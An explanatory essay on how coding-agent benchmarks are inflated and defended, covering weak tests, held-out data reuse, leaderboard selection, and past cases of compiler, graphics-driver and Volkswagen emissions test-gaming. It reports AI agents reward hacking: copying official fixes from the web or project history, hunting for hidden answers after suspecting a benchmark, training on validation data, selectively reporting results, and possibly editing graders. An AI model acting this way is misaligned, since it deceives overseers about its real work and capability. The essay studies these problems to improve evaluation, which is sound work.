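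A small gap does not necessarily mean that a program works well. Some of the agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they did not work at all and failed both sets of tests. The held-out score is more useful for deciding whether to use a program, and the gap shows how misleading the visible score is.

Broadening the visible tests does not reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's grew by 25 points. The database has only 11 held-out tests, so its improvement amounts to about three tests. Still, the mixed results suggest that some agents lacked guidance while others could not build what the specification asked for.

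Speed tests can also be too narrow. In an earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, agents optimised GPU kernels and the researchers then timed the training of a whole model that used them. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster in isolation but training was not. Zhao and colleagues count all of these as reward hacking, which is probably too harsh. If a kernel accounts for 1% of the training time, doubling its speed is a real improvement, but it saves only 0.5% of the total, which ordinary variation in timing could hide.

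Held-out tests are better at showing that a program is wrong than at showing why. In EvilGenie, they caught little that AI judges had missed, and some of the programs they flagged were honest attempts at the problem. Someone has to read the code to tell a hard-coded table of answers from a poorly designed database.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Held-out tests can be weak. SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull requests that fixed each bug. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not the many different fixes that agents would later submit.

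*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. If the official fix and an agent's fix behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. One task asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. In the original test, the *x* and *y* values were missing from the same rows. One agent's fix dropped the missing values from each list separately, which worked in that test. When only an *x* value was missing, the lists had different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

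The new tests exposed weaknesses in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. In those tasks, they rejected 170 of 599 Lite patches (each one agent's proposed fix) that had passed, and 92 of 584 Verified patches.

UTBoost also found a bug in the scoring code, which sometimes mistook a line of description in the test logs for the name of a test. Fixing it revealed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Because the same code had graded every agent, keeping it fixed made the error consistent without correcting it. In total, UTBoost overturned 345 passes, which changed 18 of the 44 places on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on the Verified one.

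*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched harder for weak tests. Its system first writes tests for the parts of the code that a fix affects. A language model then writes plausible but wrong fixes that pass the original tests, and the system adds tests to catch any that also pass the new ones. The researchers applied the system to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified as of December 2025.

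| | UTBoost | SWE-ABS without 53 doubtful tasks | SWE-ABS after correcting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which a passing patch failed | 10 of 500 | 206 of 500 | 251 of 500 |
| Passing patches rejected | 105 (1.0%) | 1,683 (15.2%) | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Average fall in agents' scores | 0.7 points | 11.2 points | 14.6 points |

Stronger tests can also reject good code. When the researchers checked the added tests by hand, they found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the official fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the final figures. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives a rejection rate of 15%, so the corrections do not account for most of the result.

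A rejected patch is not always clearly wrong. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches left out the conversion and passed, because the original test used only text passwords. They fail a new test that uses a numeric password. The paper's summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so whether these patches are wrong depends on whether Django was supposed to accept them. Other failures were more basic. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

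Weak tests inflated some agents' scores more than others, which distorted comparisons between them. The first-place agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth, while the second-place agent fell only from 77.4% to 65.4%. All 30 agents changed places. A team's comparison of two versions of one program could be distorted in the same way if the new version contains more of the mistakes that the tests overlook.

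Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. Yu and colleagues report results on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, each passed by at least one agent. The added tests rejected at least one passing patch in 97 of these tasks, or 65%, compared with 50% on Verified.

### Agents that look up the answer

Better tests do not catch a correct answer that the agent copied. Benchmarks made from real bugs are especially exposed to this because the fix is usually public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports how much copying affected scores in evaluations at Cursor, which sells an AI coding product. The evaluations used standard benchmark environments and a stricter version, in which the harness deletes the project's history before the agent starts and blocks the internet, apart from approved sites for downloading software packages.

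On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% in the standard environment to 73.0% in the strict one. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8, depending on effort.

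An AI auditor also read the records of all 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Opus 4.8, without knowing which had passed. It found that the model had located the official fix or the repaired file on the web in 57% of runs, and had found the fix in the project's history in 9%. On another task, one agent began to suspect that its bug had already been fixed, because the installed copy of the program was newer than the bug and worked correctly.

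According to the audit, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55 of every 100 tasks (0.63 × 87.1). Yet blocking the sources lowered its score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. The frequency of copying is therefore a poor measure of how much copying inflates a score. The 14-point drop is also only an estimate of that inflation, since the block may have removed legitimate help, such as online documentation.

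Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject, since it maintains its own benchmark, CursorBench, and Jain argues for benchmarks of that kind, built from private code. But the results also reflect badly on Cursor, whose model Composer lost more points on SWE-bench Pro than any other model in the study.

Researchers at NVIDIA independently found similar drops. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual after removing future changes from each project's history. They ran the agents with and without internet access, and also tried instructing them to work out the solution without consulting the official project, later changes or remembered code.

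| Model | Internet on | Internet off | Internet on, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Blocking the internet and telling the model not to copy are very different measures, but they produced almost the same scores. This makes it more likely that the lower scores reflect what the models can do without the answer.

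Disconnecting the internet barely reduced the attempts to find a solution. Three AI judges, voting by majority, still detected attempts in 59% to 91% of offline runs. Some of these attempts succeeded because the model remembered the official code from its training, which no network block can prevent. The instruction cut attempts to between 9% and 14%. People agreed with the judges about attempts in 87.8% of the Qwen runs they checked, so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging errors would not easily explain a fall this large.

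On DeepSWE, the models also tried shortcuts in more than half of their runs, but shortcuts contributed to a solution in only 3% to 8% of all runs with the internet on. The tasks are original rather than taken from old bug reports, so there is no published answer to find and searching for one does little for the score.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) examined what agents do when every known source is closed. The 20 tasks came from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed later changes from the project history, blocked the internet and allowed the agents to read files but not edit them. Each of nine models tried every task three times.

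Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway. Agents looked for later versions in the history, then for deleted changes in its raw storage, and finally for a newer copy of the program elsewhere on the computer. On one Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. It searched all these places and tried the internet before returning to the problem. These searches found nothing, so they would not have shown up in a score.

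Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Gui's classification flagged it on only one task, where it checked installed software while fixing a fault in a build system, and Gui considers that ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem, but Jain found the same model copying fixes in most of its runs. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and environments, and Jain notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told a model to keep working without stopping. Good behaviour in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well in another.

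Some of the behaviour that Gui counts is also ambiguous, since an agent might list the installed libraries for a legitimate reason. Gui believes that models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that leaked them. This is plausible because training rewards whatever passes, but the experiment did not test it. A test would require training otherwise identical models in leaky and sealed environments.

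### Qualities that tests do not measure

Even an original solution that passes strong tests can be one that a project's maintainers would reject. It may duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions, or be so convoluted that the next developer cannot safely change it. Tests can miss these problems because they don't necessarily affect the program's output.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that those projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The estimate is adjusted for this strictness.

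The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality. They rejected others because the patch did not fix the bug or broke something else, so weak tests explain part of the difference. The agents also had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, which human contributors normally do. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The models it tested date from 2024 and 2025.

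Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark that builds the maintainer's judgment into the grader. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* (2026) explains that the previous version combined held-out tests with a rubric, a list of criteria the maintainers wrote to cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

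FrontierCode 2.0 adds more criteria for thoroughness. For example, a bug report may describe a fault in one part of a program when a similar part has the same fault. A thorough agent fixes both. Some criteria are blocking, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the rubric items.

When the benchmark launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Because the score is weighted, it is not the percentage of a model's work that maintainers would merge. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, but the new tasks are also larger, so the drop does not show how much the stricter criteria matter. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

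A maintainer's past decision is also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and audits often found subtle faults in the original changes. One audit found a security vulnerability in a project's published code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

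## How have machine learning benchmarks protected held-out data?

A test set can lose its value even if nobody edits it or sees its answers, because every published score reveals a little about it. Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and then run the chosen version on the test set only once, to estimate how well it will do on new data.

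*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that people rarely use held-out data only once. They look at the score, decide what to try next, and test again on the same data.

### Why a test set wears out

Suppose a system would answer 80% of all possible cases correctly, and a team tests it on 1,000 of them. The standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The team then tests 100 variants that are exactly as good as the original and whose errors are independent. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above 80%, so the best variant will score about 83%. It would average 80% again on 1,000 new cases, so the measured gain is not real, even though the grader stayed fixed throughout.

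A larger test set reduces the inflation. With 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.4 points and the best of 100 variants scores about 81%. The inflation is also smaller when variants make the same mistakes, as real ones tend to, because shared noise doesn't favour one variant over another. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation on the smaller test set halves to about 1.6 points.

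The inflation can be much worse if each attempt uses information from earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. On average, the kept lists match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. In a simulation with 12,000 cases, 4,000 of which counted towards the score, the final list scored well above 50% on those 4,000 and about 50% on the rest.

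With *k* attempts on *n* cases, this attack inflates the score by an amount that grows like √(*k*/*n*), while picking the best of *k* attempts inflates it by about √((log *k*)/*n*). Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the inflation from picking the best by only 1.4. It would multiply the inflation from the attack by 10, but a real score would reach its ceiling before that.

### Private scores and submission limits

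Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, splits each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors submit answers for every case without knowing which part it belongs to. The leaderboard shows scores on the public part during the competition, and Kaggle ranks everyone on the private part after the deadline. The final ranking is reliable because nobody could use the private scores to choose what to try. The public scores may be inflated, and once Kaggle releases the private scores, people can tune to those too.

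Organisers can also limit how often people submit. ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in photographs, kept most of its test answers hidden and allowed each team two submissions a week. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) says the limit was meant to discourage tuning on the test data and that researchers had never abused the system.

In a letter to competitors, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015. The submission limit would have allowed about 48. The organisers explained that the extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar systems, for a "small but potentially significant advantage", and use the test data to guide its research. They said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu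 not to submit for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Its leader later told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

### Revealing less with each score

A submission limit restricts the number of scores a competitor sees. Blum and Hardt's Ladder restricts what each score reveals, so it can allow unlimited submissions:

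1. The organisers choose a step size *η*, such as 1 percentage point.
2. They score each new submission on the hidden data.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than *η*, they round its score to the nearest multiple of *η* and publish that as the new best.
4. Otherwise, they show the old best again.

Suppose the best published score is 80%. A submission that scores 80.7% gets the reply "80%", and one that scores 81.4% gets "81%". With steps of one percentage point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions a competitor makes. The replies therefore reveal little about the hidden answers, and most of the random lists in the attack would leave the published score unchanged.

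Blum and Hardt measure the Ladder's error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published best score and the true score of the best submission so far. They prove that with a suitable *η*, this error is very likely to stay below a constant times

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so even thousands of extra submissions add little to the bound. But the bound shrinks slowly as the test set grows. For 100 submissions and 1,000 cases, it is 23 percentage points before multiplying by the constant, which is useless as a guarantee. With a million cases, it falls to 2.6 points before multiplying by the constant.

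The Ladder did better in practice than this worst case suggests. Under the simulated attack, its scores stayed close to the true scores. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, only a few places in the top ten changed. They used a version that sets its own step size from the standard error of the difference between two submissions.

Extra accounts weaken the Ladder if each account has its own best score. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds, so someone with 30 accounts could force the organisers to collect about 30 times as much.

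Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout for a researcher who can study the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through a program. The researcher submits a measurement, such as a model's accuracy, and the program compares its values on the two datasets. If they are close, the program only confirms that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the researcher has overfitted, and the program returns a figure with random noise added. A model with 85% accuracy on the training data and 84.6% on the held-out data would get only a confirmation, while one with 95% and 81% would get a noisy figure.

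Confirmations reveal very little, so the program can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set. The number of times the researcher can overfit is limited to roughly the square of that size.

None of these methods helps if the answers were in a language model's training data. Organisers can avoid this by using test items written after that data was collected, but they then need new items for every generation of models. The new items may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a fair comparison has to run both old and new systems on the new items.

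### How much overfitting did researchers find?

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether a decade of reuse had made two famous test sets less reliable. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to collect 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

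This looks like severe overfitting, but the rankings hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was approximately

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 70% on the old images would score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 11.1. If later models had owed their lead to tuning on the old test set, the gap should have shrunk.

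Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. Like the original builders, they asked online workers whether each image showed the right object. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on new images that workers selected about as often as the original ones, but rose by 2.1 points on those that workers selected most often. Overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount would look just like a harder test, so the new sets can't rule it out.

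Kaggle's random split avoids this problem because the public and private parts should be equally hard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Among the top 10% of submissions, they sometimes found a mild effect, typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

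Most of the exceptions had other problems. One competition did not split its data at random. Another had a public test set of only 90 cases, and a third had about 4,000 cases from seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data are not enough to decide this, because Kaggle already limits how often people submit and the submissions came from many separate teams. In the competition that Blum and Hardt replayed, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, or about nine each.

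One explanation for these reassuring results is that competitors behave as if they were using the Ladder, paying attention only to clear improvements. Another is that many of the models are alike, which makes it less likely that one wins by luck.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. New questions arrive every day, so no fixed set of answers can leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies could still inflate their scores by testing many private versions and publishing only the best. It identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

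The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could matter. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper's figures conflict. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

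Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any company could test private versions, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that the identical copies' scores differed no more than expected by chance.

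That last point is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because picking the best of many versions exploits chance. The margins of error for the two copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then look about 20 points better than it is. Arena is right that new votes reduce this inflation. If the winner had 1,000 votes when the company chose it and then received 4,000 more, it would fall to about 4 points. A company may also use private testing to find a version that people really prefer, and that gain would last.

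The software developer Simon Willison had a different complaint, that Arena's first public response did not address companies' ability to pick their highest-scoring version and leave the other scores unpublished. The response emphasised that Arena publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena instead promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, as some of the researchers had submitted their own models to the leaderboard.

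Picking the best of 27 versions inflates a score less when the versions are similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The similarity is easy to overestimate. In one family of models, the correlation between models was 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 for the combined score that determined the ranking. The combined score gave two tests equal weight, and most of its noise came from the smaller test, on which the models differed more.

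Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even without any private testing.

### Agents that reuse a benchmark

Repeated attempts against the same test set can lead to overfitting, and an AI agent can make more attempts in a night than a Kaggle team makes in a whole competition. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw a validation score after each round but never the data behind it. Scores on separate held-out data rose alongside the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting.

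The researchers then replaced the score with a single bit showing only whether the agent had beaten its best result so far, a stricter version of the Ladder. Agents given only this bit did at least as well on the held-out data as those that saw full scores, perhaps because the changes that mattered were large enough to notice without exact figures.

But when agents could read the validation data and had instructions to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of the 102 points the researchers checked. Some agents had trained their models on the validation data.

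Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect this overfitting. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the first agent's strategy in at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text), but no validation data. A description that short can convey a sound strategy but not memorised answers. The fresh agent failed to match the first agent's validation score in all 38 overfitted cases and in 6 of the other 64.

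*AIRA2*, a research agent from Meta (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), keeps the labels hidden and scores each attempt outside the agent's environment. It uses one part of the data to guide the search and reserves another for choosing the final model. With this set-up, the agent kept improving the longer it ran. The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorising data, caused the overfitting reported for earlier agents.

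Even so, noise can lead an agent to keep changes that do not help. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), Sun, Zeng and colleagues had an agent improve a prediction program over 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, all tested on the same data. Under some existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their own method, REUSE, reduced this share to zero. It tells the agent only which proposal, if any, was accepted.

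REUSE also demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. It starts with an overall error probability *α*, such as 5%, and divides it among all the comparisons that could arise. In round *t*, after *p* accepted changes and with *K* proposals per round, each comparison gets

*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)],

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds led to an accepted change. This covers every history of decisions that the agent could have learned from.

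REUSE's drawback is that it misses small improvements. Suppose there are 10,000 test cases and eight proposals per round, and the old and new programs give different results on 5% of cases. By the paper's approximation, REUSE can reliably detect a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the gain has to be about 2.2 points to be reliably detected.

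Yet the final programs under REUSE scored within 0.04 points of those from the best competing methods, so most of the false improvements must have done little harm, and most of the small gains REUSE rejected must have added little. Sun and colleagues used one dataset and a small language model from 2024. A stronger agent might find more ways to overfit.

### What carries over to coding agents

The best-of-many problem also applies when an agent tries to make a program faster. If each timing has a random error of 1%, and the agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, the best will look about 2.5% faster. The remedy is to time the fastest version again, alongside the original program, and report only the new measurement. The same problem and remedy apply when an agent tunes a prompt or a model against a noisy score.

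The report should also give the number of attempts, because the best of 100 needs stronger evidence than a single try. Agents often omit this number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that a typical set-up keeps no record of discarded comparisons. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), leading agents refused to report statistical results selectively in one setting but reported them selectively in up to 100% of their analyses in another. The paper proposes rerunning the agent on samples of the data to estimate how its choices depend on the results. For software, the harness can log every run. Parallel agents that share results should count as one competitor, for the same reason that Baidu's 30 accounts should have.

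Ordinary software tests, unlike held-out data, are meant to be run hundreds of times. If a test correctly checks what a function must do and the function passes, the fix is real no matter how many attempts it took. But a pass is weak evidence about anything the tests do not cover, as the SpecBench results show.

Hiding the details also hurts agents' performance more in programming. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment managed with one bit of feedback per attempt, but those in ImpossibleBench solved fewer ordinary tasks when they could not see the tests. A team can let the agent read the visible tests in full and run a separate held-out suite only when the agent has finished. If the agent then gets the details of each failure and another try, the held-out tests become visible tests, and the team needs new ones for the final check.

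The mathematical guarantees carry over least to software testing because they assume that test cases are random samples from a large population. Programmers choose tests by hand, and a project may have only a few dozen held-out ones.

These protections also assume that nobody has tampered with the grader. Kaggle competitors submitted answers, and a server they could not alter compared those answers with the hidden labels. Baidu's extra accounts let it check its score more often, but the score was still calculated correctly. A coding agent may be able to edit the grader itself. The Ladder would publish a forged score of 100% as a new best, so limiting what the scores reveal helps only if the agent cannot edit the grader.

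## How have software and hardware engineers kept tests independent of the people they judge?

Kaggle could hide its answers from competitors, but makers of processors, graphics cards and cars usually know the test in advance, and some have built products that recognise it. Holding the test fixed would not have stopped them, because they did not change the test. This is special-casing on a much larger scale, and engineers had to look beyond the official score to find it.

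### Compilers that knew the benchmark

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a nonprofit that publishes sets of programs for comparing processors. A computer maker runs the programs on its machine and reports how much faster they finish than on a reference machine. SPEC normally forbids changes to the programs' source code. But the maker chooses the compiler, and may have written it, so it can tune the compiler to those exact programs.

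SPEC's first benchmark set, from 1989, had ten programs. One of them, matrix300, spent 99% of its time on a single line of code that multiplied matrices. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, several companies bought or developed compiler technology to speed it up. On one IBM machine, an enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster but had almost no effect on eight of the ten programs. A ninefold gain on one of ten programs raises their geometric mean by about 25% (9^(1/10) ≈ 1.25). SPEC dropped matrix300 in 1992.

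SPEC co-founder Mashey, in the newsgroup posts *gcc as benchmark* (1995), does not count the technique that sped up matrix300 as gaming, because it also speeds up other matrix programs. Mashey objects to optimisations that help almost nothing except the benchmark, and even more to compilers that detect the benchmark. One Fortran compiler searched the code for "DONGARRA", the name of the LINPACK benchmark's author. If it found the name, it treated the program as LINPACK and produced ideal code for it.

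Mashey considers fast code that is wrong in a way the benchmark doesn't detect to be the worst case. Intel's compiler had this problem with eqntott, a program in the 1992 set. An optimisation aimed at a few lines of eqntott raised the overall integer score by about 20%, but the compiler made a mistake that could end a loop too early. The program still gave the right answer on the benchmark's data. Mashey credits people at Motorola and IBM, Intel's competitors, with finding the error.

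In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to results that computer makers had obtained with a 2022 version of Intel's compiler. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reproduces the warning, which says the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, a converter for XML documents. SPEC kept the old results for historical reference but said it would not publish new ones that used the optimisation. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results were affected.

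ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares servers with two similar Intel processors. The newer processor, tested with a later compiler that lacked the optimisation, was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on the XML converter. The article estimates that the optimisation raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. Even a 5% rise would mean the compiler made the XML converter about 63% faster (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). SPEC did not explain in its note how it had found the optimisation, which Intel had already removed.

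The note cited an existing rule favouring widely applicable optimisations. The SPEC rules for the 2026 edition make that principle testable by banning "benchmark specials", which are optimisations tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably apply to independent code. An optimisation counts as a special if the benchmark's name or file path triggers it, or if the compiler contains part of the benchmark's code. A maker can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up independently written, real-world code by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs. If the evidence conflicts or neither side can prove its case, SPEC considers less direct evidence, such as whether a community-developed compiler has adopted the optimisation. Under these rules, the matrix300 technique would probably be acceptable, but the search for "DONGARRA" would not.

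Other rules limit tuning and make it visible. Every maker must report a "base" score, using the same compiler settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, with narrow exceptions. It must also describe everything that affected the speed in enough detail for others to reproduce the result.

SPEC has no independent auditor. It assumes that testers are honest and relies partly on competitors to check each other's results. If a company publicises a score, any SPEC member can ask for the raw files, and the company has ten working days to supply them. When SPEC (2026) released the new edition in May, the committee in charge included AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia. Competitors have the skill and motive to find each other's tricks, but less reason to object to a trick they all use.

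### Graphics drivers that recognised 3DMark03

3DMark03 measures how fast a graphics card can render scenes like those in a video game. The card's maker also supplies the driver, the software that passes a program's instructions to the card. The *Audit Report* (2003) by Futuremark, which made 3DMark03, identified eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers recognised parts of the benchmark, in most cases apparently to reduce the work.

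The camera follows the same path in every test, so a driver can skip anything that the camera never shows. Members of Futuremark's paid beta programme had a version with a camera they could steer. When they turned it, the sky ended abruptly just outside the usual view. In the same scene, the driver replaced the benchmark's instructions for drawing water with faster ones that produced a similar but not identical picture.

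Futuremark then made small changes to the benchmark's code, such as swapping two registers (storage slots in the processor), that affected neither the picture nor the amount of work. A driver that gave the benchmark no special treatment should have scored the same. The score of an Nvidia GeForceFX 5900 Ultra fell 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. (Futuremark reports a 24.1% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score.) A card from Nvidia's rival ATI lost 1.9%, almost entirely in one scene, so ATI's driver had apparently detected that scene too.

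Futuremark released the altered program as a new version and recommended particular drivers to use with it. TechSpot's *Futuremark disabling certain NVIDIA driver results* reports that Futuremark also stopped publishing scores from three other Nvidia drivers that it could not verify, and encouraged people to use only official releases. But the new version was also a fixed program, and Futuremark acknowledged that later drivers might be written to recognise it.

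Futuremark was not entirely independent of the companies it judged. Graphics card makers helped fund 3DMark by paying to join its beta programme. Nvidia had recently left the programme, and Futuremark denied that the audit was revenge. In a joint statement with Nvidia the following month, Futuremark withdrew the word "cheat" and called the drivers' behaviour application-specific optimisation.

### Cars that recognised the emissions test

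US regulators test a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a set pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected when the car was being tested and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

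US rules already banned "defeat devices", defined, with some exceptions, as devices that weaken emissions controls under conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016). But a laboratory test could not expose a car that controlled its emissions properly only in the laboratory.

The evidence came from road tests in California, where researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car met it on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly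 ones. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for fault codes and tested them with warm engines, which normally produce less nitrogen oxide than cold ones. A breakdown or a cold start was therefore an unlikely explanation, but this did not prove cheating, and the researchers limited their conclusions to the three cars. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes how the board and the EPA investigated further and demanded an explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, more than a year after the road tests, and later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

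That same month, Bunker's letter *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (2015) told manufacturers to expect additional tests under normal driving conditions. It did not specify the routes or speeds, which makes the tests harder for software to recognise.

The European Union voted for its first rules on road tests in May 2015, before the scandal. Binding limits followed in 2017, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the rules. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Regulators later reduced this to 1.43 times and then 1.10 times, which mainly allows for error in the portable equipment. Manufacturers must also publish their road-test data. DieselNet credits the road test with greatly improving compliance, although the penalties and publicity probably helped too.

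### Applying the same checks to software

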